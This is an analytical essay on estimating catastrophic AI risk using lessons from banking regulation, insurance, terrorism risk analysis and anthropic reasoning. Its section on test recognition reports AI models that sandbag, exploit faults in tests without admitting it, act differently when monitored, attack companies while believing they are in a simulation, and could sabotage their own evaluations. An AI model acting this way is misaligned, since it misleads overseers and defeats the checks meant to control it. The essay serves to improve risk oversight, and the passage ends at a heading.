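Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender, had bought long-dated bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, but its capital ratio still looked strong because the ratio excluded those losses. When depositors withdrew their money in 2023, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, and it collapsed. HSBC bought the British arm, so the British customers kept access to their money.

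Woods also drew a lesson from the case for smaller banks, which often lack the kind of debt that authorities can write down in a failure. He said regulators were looking for another way to keep such banks open. Parliament has since passed the Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act 2025, which the government's *Banking Act 2009 special resolution regime code of practice* now takes into account.

### How terminal risk accumulates

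Suppose supervisors estimate that each of 100 banks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, the level behind the 99.9% standard. If they are right, one bank will fail every ten years on average. If the true risk is 1 in 100, about ten will fail in that time. Assuming failures are independent, the chance of four or more in a decade is about 2% if the risk is 1 in 1,000 and 99% if it is 1 in 100, so supervisors who see that many have good reason to reject the lower estimate. They can then correct a tenfold error while most of the banks are still open.

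A terminal event can happen only once. The table shows the chance that it happens within a given period if the yearly risk stays constant.

| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A single bank with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of failing has a 4.9% chance of failing within 50 years. The economy can recover from one bank's failure, so a level of risk that is reasonable for a bank may be far too high for an event that allows no recovery.

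The total need not keep growing at this rate. If safety research halved a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 every ten years, the chance of a terminal event would be about 1.9% over 50 years and would never exceed about 2%.

Having many banks makes it easier to cope when one fails, but each additional AI developer that could cause a terminal event raises the total risk. If five developers each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, the chance of at least one such event over 50 years would be 22%. A regulator would have to choose an acceptable total risk and divide it among the developers. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000 a year, it could allow each of the five only 1 in 50,000.

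### Holding money in reserve

Capital serves three purposes for a bank. It compensates creditors if the bank fails, it gives the owners a reason to be careful because their own money is at stake, and it lets the bank survive a loss that would otherwise ruin it. If a rule made AI developers hold capital, that capital might serve only some of these purposes.

A former investment-bank trader has proposed online that developers hold a reserve equal to a percentage of their revenue from tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and developers charge for. In an illustrative scale, the reserve is 1–3% for a specialised model whose outputs are mostly provably correct, 5–10% for a general model that has passed outside testing, and 20–35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify.

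This reserve would compensate for only a small part of the harm from a very large catastrophe. A developer with $50 billion a year in token revenue and a 35% reserve would hold $17.5 billion. If a catastrophe killed a million people and courts awarded just $1 million for each death, the bill would be $1 trillion, or about 57 times the reserve. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable". His category includes extinction, disasters that stop the courts from working, and losses too large for any plausible insurance policy.

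A commenter on the reserve proposal objected that banks hold capital because they create financial risks directly, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI are mainly concerned about extinction and livelihoods. The former trader agreed that these matter more than money, but defended the reserve as an incentive and as probably the only means of pressure policymakers have.

The size of that incentive depends on how much it costs to hold the reserve. If investors want a 10% return and the reserve earns 4% in safe assets, each $1 billion held costs the developer $60 million a year. Cutting the reserve from 35% of revenue to 10% would free $12.5 billion and save $750 million a year. That would pay for a lot of safety work, but it is only 1.5% of the developer's revenue.

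In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says his gut feeling is that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash reserves, or even $80 billion. He thinks other pressures, such as the race for market share, may matter at least as much. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.

Token revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A developer might use its most capable AI model only for its own research, and that model would then earn nothing from customers and require no reserve. No reserve, however large, would protect anyone directly, because setting money aside does not stop an AI model from escaping.

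### Safeguards instead of money

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a buffer of safeguards for the AI models that developers use internally. Riskier models would need more testing, tighter restrictions and more independent audits.

The size of the buffer depends on three measures. The main one estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

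Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. In Mehta's hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 calculations and uses it as a research agent. The best estimates, 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, give a score of 3.15 × 10^25. Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, the regulator uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. The score rises to 6.4 × 10^25, and the model moves into the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. Scoring models this way gives developers a reason to disclose more.

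The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for less if the testers depend on the developer or have limited access to the model. In the example, 1,680 hours of testing count as only 588, and the strictest tier requires 1,000. With Mehta's weights, the developer's own team would need about 1,370 more hours to close the gap. A government institute would need 1,030 with its present access but only 412 with full access, so giving outside testers more access would be the quickest way to close it.

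The last measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The example model scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, so the developer must restrict its network access, stop it from writing to a software pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools for now.

Unlike a cash reserve, these controls could help prevent a terminal event. But Mehta's scores aren't derived from a probability, as a bank's capital requirement is, so nobody can say whether a model that meets all the requirements has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe. Multiplying the factors also gives a very capable model a score near zero if it has almost no reach, even though its reach could grow quickly once somebody connected it to other systems. Mehta sets a minimum value for reach to address this, but that minimum, like the other thresholds, still needs calibrating.

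He also acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in several ways. Auditors cannot check an AI model's capability against a balance sheet, no market continuously reprices the risk a developer creates, and AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend to the system in a crisis. He accepts that the ratios and tiers could give false assurance, and proposes to calibrate them through exercises, such as a simulated attempt to steal a model. These exercises would usefully measure how quickly people respond, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

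### Charging for a loss that nobody could pay

When an insurer cannot cover a disaster, the government often pays. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that this does not work for extinction, because governments would be unable to pay too. Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run, based on the risk the run creates. The fee would give developers an incentive to reduce that risk, and the government would spend the money on safety research and other public programmes.

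Suppose officials value the harm from a disaster at $10 trillion. If a training run adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing it, the fee is $100 million. At 1 in 1,000, the fee is $10 billion. The fee therefore depends on a probability estimate of a kind that nobody has been able to validate.

Trout would get the estimate by surveying experts, including the developers, and would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. This can encourage honesty, and the government could ignore a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee. But if the experts honestly make the same mistake, the fee will still be wrong.

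Weil prefers to make developers pay after a near miss. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research organisation, he argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. For example, if a catastrophe would do $5 trillion in damage and 1,000 small incidents occur for each one, punitive damages of $5 billion per incident would make developers pay for the whole risk in advance.

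Courts can punish near misses only if small incidents happen first. If an AI system behaved well until it caused a terminal event, there would be no near miss to punish, a limit Weil recognises in a LawAI blog post. Trout adds that courts would struggle to estimate how closely an incident was related to a catastrophe, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work.

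### Does survival show that the risk was low?

Nobody would be left to observe a human extinction, so outcomes analysis cannot use one to show that the risk was underestimated. Anyone who looks back at history will find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was. Researchers disagree about whether this survival is still evidence that the risk is low.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the survivors' record of past catastrophes can be misleading. Its example is a huge volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given period and a 10% chance that humans survive it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also still be living on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 50 of the 550 planets with people (one in 11) would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who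 used that share as their estimate would put the risk at 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

The error in estimating an event's probability from history grows as the event becomes deadlier. If a type of eruption always kills everyone, nobody will ever find one in their past, so Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence" in estimates of such events based on history. The "anthropic shadow" in their paper's title refers to the histories that nobody could observe.

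A fishing analogy makes their view attractive. A net with six-inch holes catches only larger fish, so the catch is little evidence of how many small fish are in the pond.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out survival as evidence. People rarely survive for long when the risk is high, so a long history of survival suggests that the risk is low. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. The table compares two possible risks, again with a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

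| | If the risk is 1 in 2 per period | If the risk is 1 in 11 per period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times as likely under the higher risk, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival is about 280 times as likely under the lower risk. Survival and the record together are therefore about 72 times as likely under the lower risk, which matches the frequency in the record.

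Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, safe from Earth's volcanoes. She could have seen life on Earth end, so she can treat its survival as ordinary evidence of low risk. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows all the same facts. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason for this to affect their estimates of volcanic risk.

The disagreement is about whether people should take their own existence for granted before looking at the evidence. If they do, their survival cannot be evidence that the risk is low. Thomas thinks it should count as evidence, though he accepts that his full analysis depends on a disputed question about when people should match their beliefs to known probabilities.

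The essay *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* offers some support by testing two rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence. One treats you as a random person in whichever world exists, and the other also gives more weight to worlds with more people. In the essay's example, the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, with both equally likely at first. The chance of survival was therefore either 1% or 90%, so under both theories, having survived makes the lower risk 90 times as likely as the higher one. The theories agree because the worlds still possible after survival have the same population.

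Thomas has the stronger case, because a defender of the anthropic shadow has to explain why Jack and Jill should disagree when they know the same facts about Earth. But the dispute hardly affects the result for AI, because even if survival counts as evidence, a few years without extinction, like a single bank's clean record, can barely separate a yearly risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000.

His argument also supports counting precursors without adjusting for histories nobody could have observed. But Jack knows how deadly an eruption is, whereas nobody knows how likely an AI precursor is to escalate. If six independent precursors all ended without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the chance of escalation is still 39%.

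### When failed banks drop out of the data

Loss data can have a similar gap if they exclude banks that have failed. Suppose 100 banks start sharing their losses, and five of them are each ruined by a fraud over the next ten years. An analyst with records from only the 95 surviving banks finds no ruinous fraud in 950 bank-years, and the method for clean records then gives a 95% upper bound of 0.32% a year. An analyst who follows all 100 banks from the start finds five cases in about 975 bank-years, or 0.51% a year, a rate the first analyst would wrongly rule out.

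The problem is how the analyst chose the banks. Thomas makes the same distinction with an example about diet. If a researcher looks for 100-year-olds who eat Mediterranean food, their long lives are very weak evidence about the diet. If the researcher had chosen people at random when they were young and they had all lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

A pool can fix this by keeping the records of members that fail, and supervisors, courts and administrators will usually have records too. The same fix would work if an AI developer went bankrupt after an accident. But after human extinction, there would be no outside observer to complete the data.

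### Catastrophes that people survive

Some events that the law calls catastrophic would not raise most of these difficulties. An AI-enabled attack that caused just over $1 billion in damage would meet California's threshold, but courts and insurers would still be operating afterwards. Trout estimates that commercial insurance could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Using company finances from mid-2025, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, but many AI start-ups could not.

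For these events, capital and insurance can compensate victims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that leading developers could jointly own a non-profit insurer that covers them all. Insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes borrowing from the rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, even if it was not at fault, but its liability would be capped so that insurers could cover it.

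Society can still learn from losses that are far too large to compensate. If an AI-enabled epidemic killed a million people, no developer could pay for the harm, but society would survive to absorb the loss. Investigators could still establish the cause and correct the risk models, and the authorities could shut down similar AI models.

As Trout argues, preventing survivable catastrophes may also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two are correlated. Better security might prevent both a costly theft of an AI model and a far worse misuse of it later. It would do less to prevent an extinction event with a different cause.

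A developer should therefore estimate survivable and terminal catastrophes separately. A total risk of 1% a year might consist of a 0.95% risk of events that society could recover from and a 0.05% risk of events that it could not. The developer could insure against part of the first risk and use any incidents to improve its estimate. The second risk would add up to about 2.5% over 50 years, and the developer would have to reduce it without ever observing such an event.

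## What changes if someone is trying to cause the event?

A yearly risk of 0.05% is useful only if the danger has a fairly steady rate. Earthquakes strike whether or not a city has prepared for them, but a terrorist, a thief or a dishonest employee can wait for a better day, look for a weaker target, or drop a method that has stopped working. The frequency of attacks then depends on the attackers' choices, which change as the defences do. A record of past attacks may mostly describe methods that attackers have since abandoned.

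### Why the average misleads

Suppose there are three ways to get dangerous help from an AI model, and they succeed 2%, 2% and 10% of the time. If attackers choose at random, 4.7% of attempts succeed. The developer then cuts the success rate of the first way to 1%, which lowers the average to 4.3%. An attacker who knows the best way still succeeds 10% of the time.

| Safeguards | Attacker picks at random | Attacker picks the best route |
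|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.7% | 10% |
| First route cut to 1% | 4.3% | 10% |
| Third route cut to 2% | 2% | 2% |

A margin of conservatism may not cover the difference. Raising the original average by half gives 7%, which is still too low. If the three routes are independent, an attacker who can try all of them has an even higher chance of success, 13.6%. This matters for chatbots, because a user loses very little when a request is refused and can try again.

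The success rate can also rise when the safeguards stay the same. For example, if about five of 100 people a year succeed when they choose a route at random, ten might succeed once somebody posts the best route online. Better safeguards can reduce the number of attempts, because some people won't bother with a method that works one time in 50. An analyst who estimates attempts and success rates separately will miss both effects.

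Banks have seen criminals adapt to their defenses. When British banks introduced payment cards with chips, which are hard to copy, criminals turned to online and telephone purchases, where the chip gave no protection. Attackers also choose when to act. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers of almost $1 billion from its account in New York and got away with $81 million. They sent the orders as the Bangladeshi weekend began, after disabling the printer that would have alerted staff, so error rates for payments on ordinary working days would have been a poor guide to the risk that weekend.

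### A trader who supplied his own risk figures

An insider can attack the risk estimate itself. John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, an American bank owned by Allied Irish Banks, began losing heavily on the Japanese yen around 1997. Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002) explains how he hid the losses.

Allfirst monitored Rusnak's trading mainly with Value at Risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose in all but the worst cases. The bank's risk model simulated 1,000 sets of market prices and took the tenth-worst result, a loss the portfolio should exceed only about 1% of the time. Rusnak's VaR limit was $1.55 million.

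Rusnak entered fictitious options (contracts to buy or sell currency at a set price) that appeared to offset his real bets, so the simulation showed a smaller loss. He also invented trades made late in the day. The employee who was supposed to independently check his value at risk (VaR) used a spreadsheet that took these trades from Rusnak's computer. Investigators found such entries on 52 of the 58 days they sampled. Checking the next day's records would have shown that the trades did not exist.

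According to the bank's systems, Rusnak rarely exceeded his limit. *Yet Another Scandal*, a business-school case study by Nahata and Stauber, reports that his losses had reached $89.9 million by the end of 1999, $300.8 million a year later and $674 million by the end of 2001. The final total was $691.2 million.

A better simulation would not have helped, because its inputs were false. Back-testing would probably have failed too, because the fictitious options hid Rusnak's losses as well as his risk, and a reviewer would have been comparing two falsified figures. Staff discovered the fraud in early 2002, when they finally telephoned the banks on the other side of his supposed trades and learned that those banks had no record of the trades.

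A reviewer of an AI risk estimate should ask who controls each input, because someone planning an attack can lie about their job and spread harmless-looking requests over several accounts. A developer's log of attempted misuse contains only the attempts the developer detected, so an empty log supports a low estimate only if the monitoring system catches attempts planted by testers.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

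Researchers argued over how to estimate deliberate attacks long before they applied the question to AI. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies adopted a formula that many risk analysts still use:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage from a successful attack. The cyberattack estimate in the six-step method has the same structure, with the numbers of attackers and attempts as the threat.

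Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between the three terms. For example, a break-in at a building might have a 90% chance of success on half of all days and a 10% chance on the rest, an average of 50%. If an attacker tries on half of all days, multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of a successful break-in on a given day. But if the attacker tries only on the days with a 90% chance of success, the true figure is 45%.

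In the same year, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk. The department had asked experts for the probability of each choice a terrorist might make, as though they were random events like equipment failures. The committee concluded that such a probability should be "an output of analysis, not an input", and that analysts should work out what an attacker would do from the attacker's goals, resources and knowledge of the defences. It also found mathematical errors, and advised the department not to use the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

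*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposed keeping probabilities for chance events but assuming the attacker chooses whichever option does the most expected damage. In the example of the three routes, this method would give 10% instead of 4.7%.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended the use of probabilities for terrorism. It argued that every probability, whether of a storm or a terrorist attack, depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that expected damage is a useful first indicator of risk. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack.

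### When the attacker knows more

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that an estimate can change the behaviour it describes. Suppose a government publishes a ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees it might avoid the top two, because the government will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too hard. Publishing the ranking has then made it wrong, because the middle attack is now the most likely. AI developers face the same difficulty when they publish risk reports, though keeping every detail secret would prevent outsiders from finding mistakes.

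Secrecy doesn't solve the whole problem, as another of their examples shows. An attacker can strike one of two ports, with a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The government can afford either to defend one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or to defend both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port.

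If the attacker knows only these odds, he will choose B, and the government should defend it heavily. But if he can first find out whether an attack on B would work, he will attack B when it would (60% of the time) and otherwise try A. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures.

| Defence | Attacker knows only the odds | Attacker can check B first | Attacker can check both first |
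|---|---|---|---|
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last column, the attacker chooses A if both would work.) Even if the government's 30% and 60% are accurate, they do not show which defence is better, because that depends on what the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox recommend robust decisions, which limit the expected damage whatever the attacker might know. Here that means defending both ports lightly, even though this leads to more deaths if the attacker cannot do any research.

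AI could make the problem harder, since an attacker might use an AI model to do the research. He can also test a chatbot's safeguards from an ordinary account before he needs to get past them.

Past incidents can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox give invented records for two types of attack:

| | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
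| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group of attackers succeeds about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because skilled attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against type A, and if this pushes skilled attackers towards type B, more attacks will succeed. A shared database of AI misuse should therefore record how skilled the attackers were, where investigators can tell.

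Ezell objected that small examples do not prove that the alternative methods would work on real terrorism. Brown and Cox's reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), points out that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. It also argues that analysts cannot account for what terrorists know when terrorists know more than they do. Both points are sound, but neither shows that the robust alternative is practical for thousands of targets. Brown and Cox go too far when they say that expert forecasts of what adversaries will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. In later geopolitical tournaments, some forecasters stayed accurate over time, at least on short-range questions.

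A later National Academies committee drew on both sides. Its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes treating risk as "a function of" threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break it into parts. That wording does not require multiplying the three. The committee also cited Cox's paper when it warned that pitfalls in risk analysis tools can sometimes invalidate the results.

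### What each side would accept for AI misuse

Ezell and colleagues would probably accept a risk model in which experts estimate the number of attackers and their choice of method, provided the experts revise these estimates as they learn more. Cox and the 2008 committee would probably accept expert estimates for technical questions, such as how often a method gets past a safeguard, but would want the choice of method to come from a model of what the attacker wants and knows.

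Both sides could accept a conditional estimate, such as "an attacker with a biology degree who uses the best route we know of has a 10% chance of getting a workable plan". Testers can check this by playing the attacker, which is called red teaming. The 2008 committee recommended red teaming as a way to validate scenarios, but warned that it reveals weaknesses without showing which defence is the better investment.

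For choosing safeguards, Cox has the stronger case. A developer with three routes should start with the 10% one, which it can decide without knowing how many people will try. But a regulator that wants to limit the yearly risk needs the number of attackers, as does anyone comparing misuse with an accident, so somebody has to estimate it, as Ezell and colleagues would say. The developer should publish that guess separately from the tested success rates and recalculate both whenever it changes a safeguard, since attackers may respond.

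### When the AI model recognises the test

Banks have no close equivalent of an AI model that behaves differently because it recognises a test. A bank may prepare for a familiar stress test, but its loans default at the same rate whether or not anyone is reviewing them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). The technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, adds that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

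Test results then stop being a representative sample of what the AI model will do in use. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, the harmful rate in testing is 0.05 × 2%, or 0.1%. If it also mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, the rate in use is 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%, which is 18 times the rate in testing.

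Running more tests does not remove this error. After 10,000 independent tests without a harmful act, the method for clean records gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03%. If the model recognised 9,000 of the tests, only the other 1,000 are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the bound rises to 0.3%. If it recognised all of them, the bound is 100%. The developer usually can't tell which case applies, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The unrecognised tests may also be unrepresentative of real use, for example because they resemble only the simplest tasks.

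Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is in ordinary use, if the model takes more risks when it believes nothing is real. In the 2026 break-ins, AI models attacked real companies while reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. Tests of ability can mislead in both directions. A model may hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may complete a task by exploiting a fault in the test. AISI says that every model it tested for such exploits attempted them, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Since the direction of the error is uncertain, a reviewer cannot correct it by always raising the estimate.

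Records of real use would be a better sample, but a developer learns about harmful acts in real use through monitoring, which AISI says is getting harder. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends preserving AI models' readable reasoning, because much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from it. IAPS also notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems for evaluating those same models. A misaligned model could sabotage its own test that way. Of the AI cases, this most resembles Allfirst, where the person under review supplied figures for the review. A developer could avoid this problem by having people, or at least a different company's model, check the test systems.

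### Firms that estimate their own risk

The company producing an estimate may also want it to be low. A low estimate lets a bank hold less capital, and it may let an AI developer release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards.

Economists have found this bias in banks' internal models. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied loans in Germany after the Basel II rules let banks use their own estimates, and found that banks systematically understated risk, especially when they had more to gain. Matthew Plosser and João Santos, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the estimates that US banks gave for borrowers they had lent to jointly. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Safer customers can't explain this difference, because the borrowers were the same.

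People can understate risk without lying. In January 2012, a JPMorgan Chase trading unit that had exceeded its VaR limit adopted a new risk model, which cut its measured risk by about half. The bank later found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by a sum instead of an average, which made prices look less volatile. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year. The error may have been an honest mistake, but people near a limit have little reason to look for mistakes that help them stay under it.

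Small choices can compound in the same way. If an AI risk estimate multiplies ten inputs, and a developer sets each one 20% below its best guess, the result is about a tenth of what the best guesses would give (0.8^10). A reviewer who checks the inputs one at a time might accept them all, because each value is defensible.

A regulator could adapt the comparison of joint loans by asking several developers and an independent team to estimate the same risk from the same AI model, then checking whether the model's owner gives a lower figure than the others. This could reveal bias without waiting for a catastrophe, although rivals might exaggerate the risk to slow a competitor down. Comparing the developers' figures would not reveal an underestimate they all shared, so the independent team would need access to the model and the standing to get the estimate changed.

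## How long does an estimate stay valid when AI changes quickly?

Even an independently checked estimate describes only one AI model, with particular safeguards and users, on a particular date. Many AI risks are non-stationary, meaning their probability changes over time, so an estimate can become wrong even if nobody made a mistake. Banks have this problem too, but most of their risks change slowly or rise and fall with the economy.

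### How banks deal with changing risk

Banks smooth out the economic cycle by taking long-run averages. Suppose 0.5% of a bank's borrowers default in each of seven good years and 2.5% in each of three bad ones. The ten-year average is 1.1%, and the Basel rules tell banks to base their default probabilities on this kind of average. A bank that used only the latest year would hold the least capital at the end of a boom, just before defaults rose and it needed more.

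If defaults differ from the forecast, the bank can recalibrate. For example, if its risk model predicted 100 defaults and 150 happened, it might raise every borrower's estimated probability of default by half. This works if the model still ranks borrowers correctly. Otherwise, the bank has to rebuild the model.

When a bank knows about a change that its data do not yet show, it can apply an overlay, a temporary adjustment to the model's output. An overlay resembles a category B margin, except that it can also lower an estimate. The Federal Reserve lists overlays among the possible responses when monitoring shows that a model no longer performs as expected. It also advises further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use, and ties the frequency of validation partly to how often and how much the model changes. Until that work is finished, the bank can limit what it uses the model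 for.

These methods assume that change is slow enough, or cyclical enough, for old data to stay relevant. Suppose instead that a default rate doubles every year, from 0.1% in the first year to 1.6% in the fifth. The five-year average is 0.62%, but the rate in the sixth year will be 3.2%, about five times as high.

The assumption has led banks both to underestimate and to overestimate losses. Before the 2007–08 crisis, many calculated VaR from a few calm years, and their losses then exceeded it far more often than they should have. The Basel Committee responded in 2009 by requiring banks to also calculate VaR with data from a year of severe market stress. In 2020, US unemployment jumped from 3.5% to almost 15% in two months. Risk models built on earlier recessions predicted a surge in defaults, but government payments and payment holidays kept defaults low, and many banks used overlays to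 correct the models' estimates.

In both cases, banks could collect new data once conditions had changed. If a risk keeps growing, the new data are soon out of date too.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the hazard, meaning the chance of an AI catastrophe per month, doubles every four months. This doubling time is an assumption, since nobody has measured one. A month a year ago then carried only an eighth of today's risk, so a year without a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it seems. If d is the doubling time in months, the exposure in each period, counted in months at today's level, is:

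past 12 months = (d / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−12/d))

next 12 months = (d / ln 2) × (2^(12/d) − 1)

| Assumed doubling time | Past 12 months | Next 12 months | Next ÷ past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.0 | 40 | 8 |
| 7 months | 7.0 | 23 | 3.3 |
| 12 months | 8.7 | 17 | 2 |
| 24 months | 10.1 | 14 | 1.4 |
| No change | 12 | 12 | 1 |

If exposure doubles every four months, the past year's total equals only about five months at today's level, and the next year's total will be eight times the past year's. Multiplying today's monthly risk by 12 would therefore understate next year's risk by a factor of more than three, as long as the risk is small.

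A longer record adds little evidence because the early years carried so little risk. Even an endless record without a catastrophe would provide only as much evidence as 5.8 months at today's risk level, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe in one month at that level could never fall below about 40%.

The hazard could also fall. If better safeguards halved it every four months, a clean record over the past year would be as strong evidence as a clean record over 40 months at today's hazard level. A developer that relies on this should have to show that the safeguards are improving faster than the danger is growing.

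### How fast are AI models changing?

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates as 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At that pace, the time horizon doubles about every three and a half months, compared with seven months in METR's older estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the revised figures, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

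Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one score, using its version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI, and its series of scores runs to October 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

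Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Epoch AI separately found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability but could not determine a precise rate.

These differences would matter a lot if hazard followed the scores. Suppose a hazard had been doubling every eight months and its growth sped up by the same factor as the scores. After a year, it would be about three times today's level if the factor were 1.1, seven times if it were 1.9, and 20 times if it were 2.9.

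Outsiders also learn of the change late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Readers cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

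### A report that was close to its limit

Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research is an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the baseline is the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot, though to less than twice the earlier pace. According to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below two in a private version and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

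METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public wording obscured how soon the conclusion might expire, since a value of 1.97 would reach the threshold with a rise of only 1.5%.

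Cotra used METR's assessment to conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### Why benchmark gains do not measure hazard

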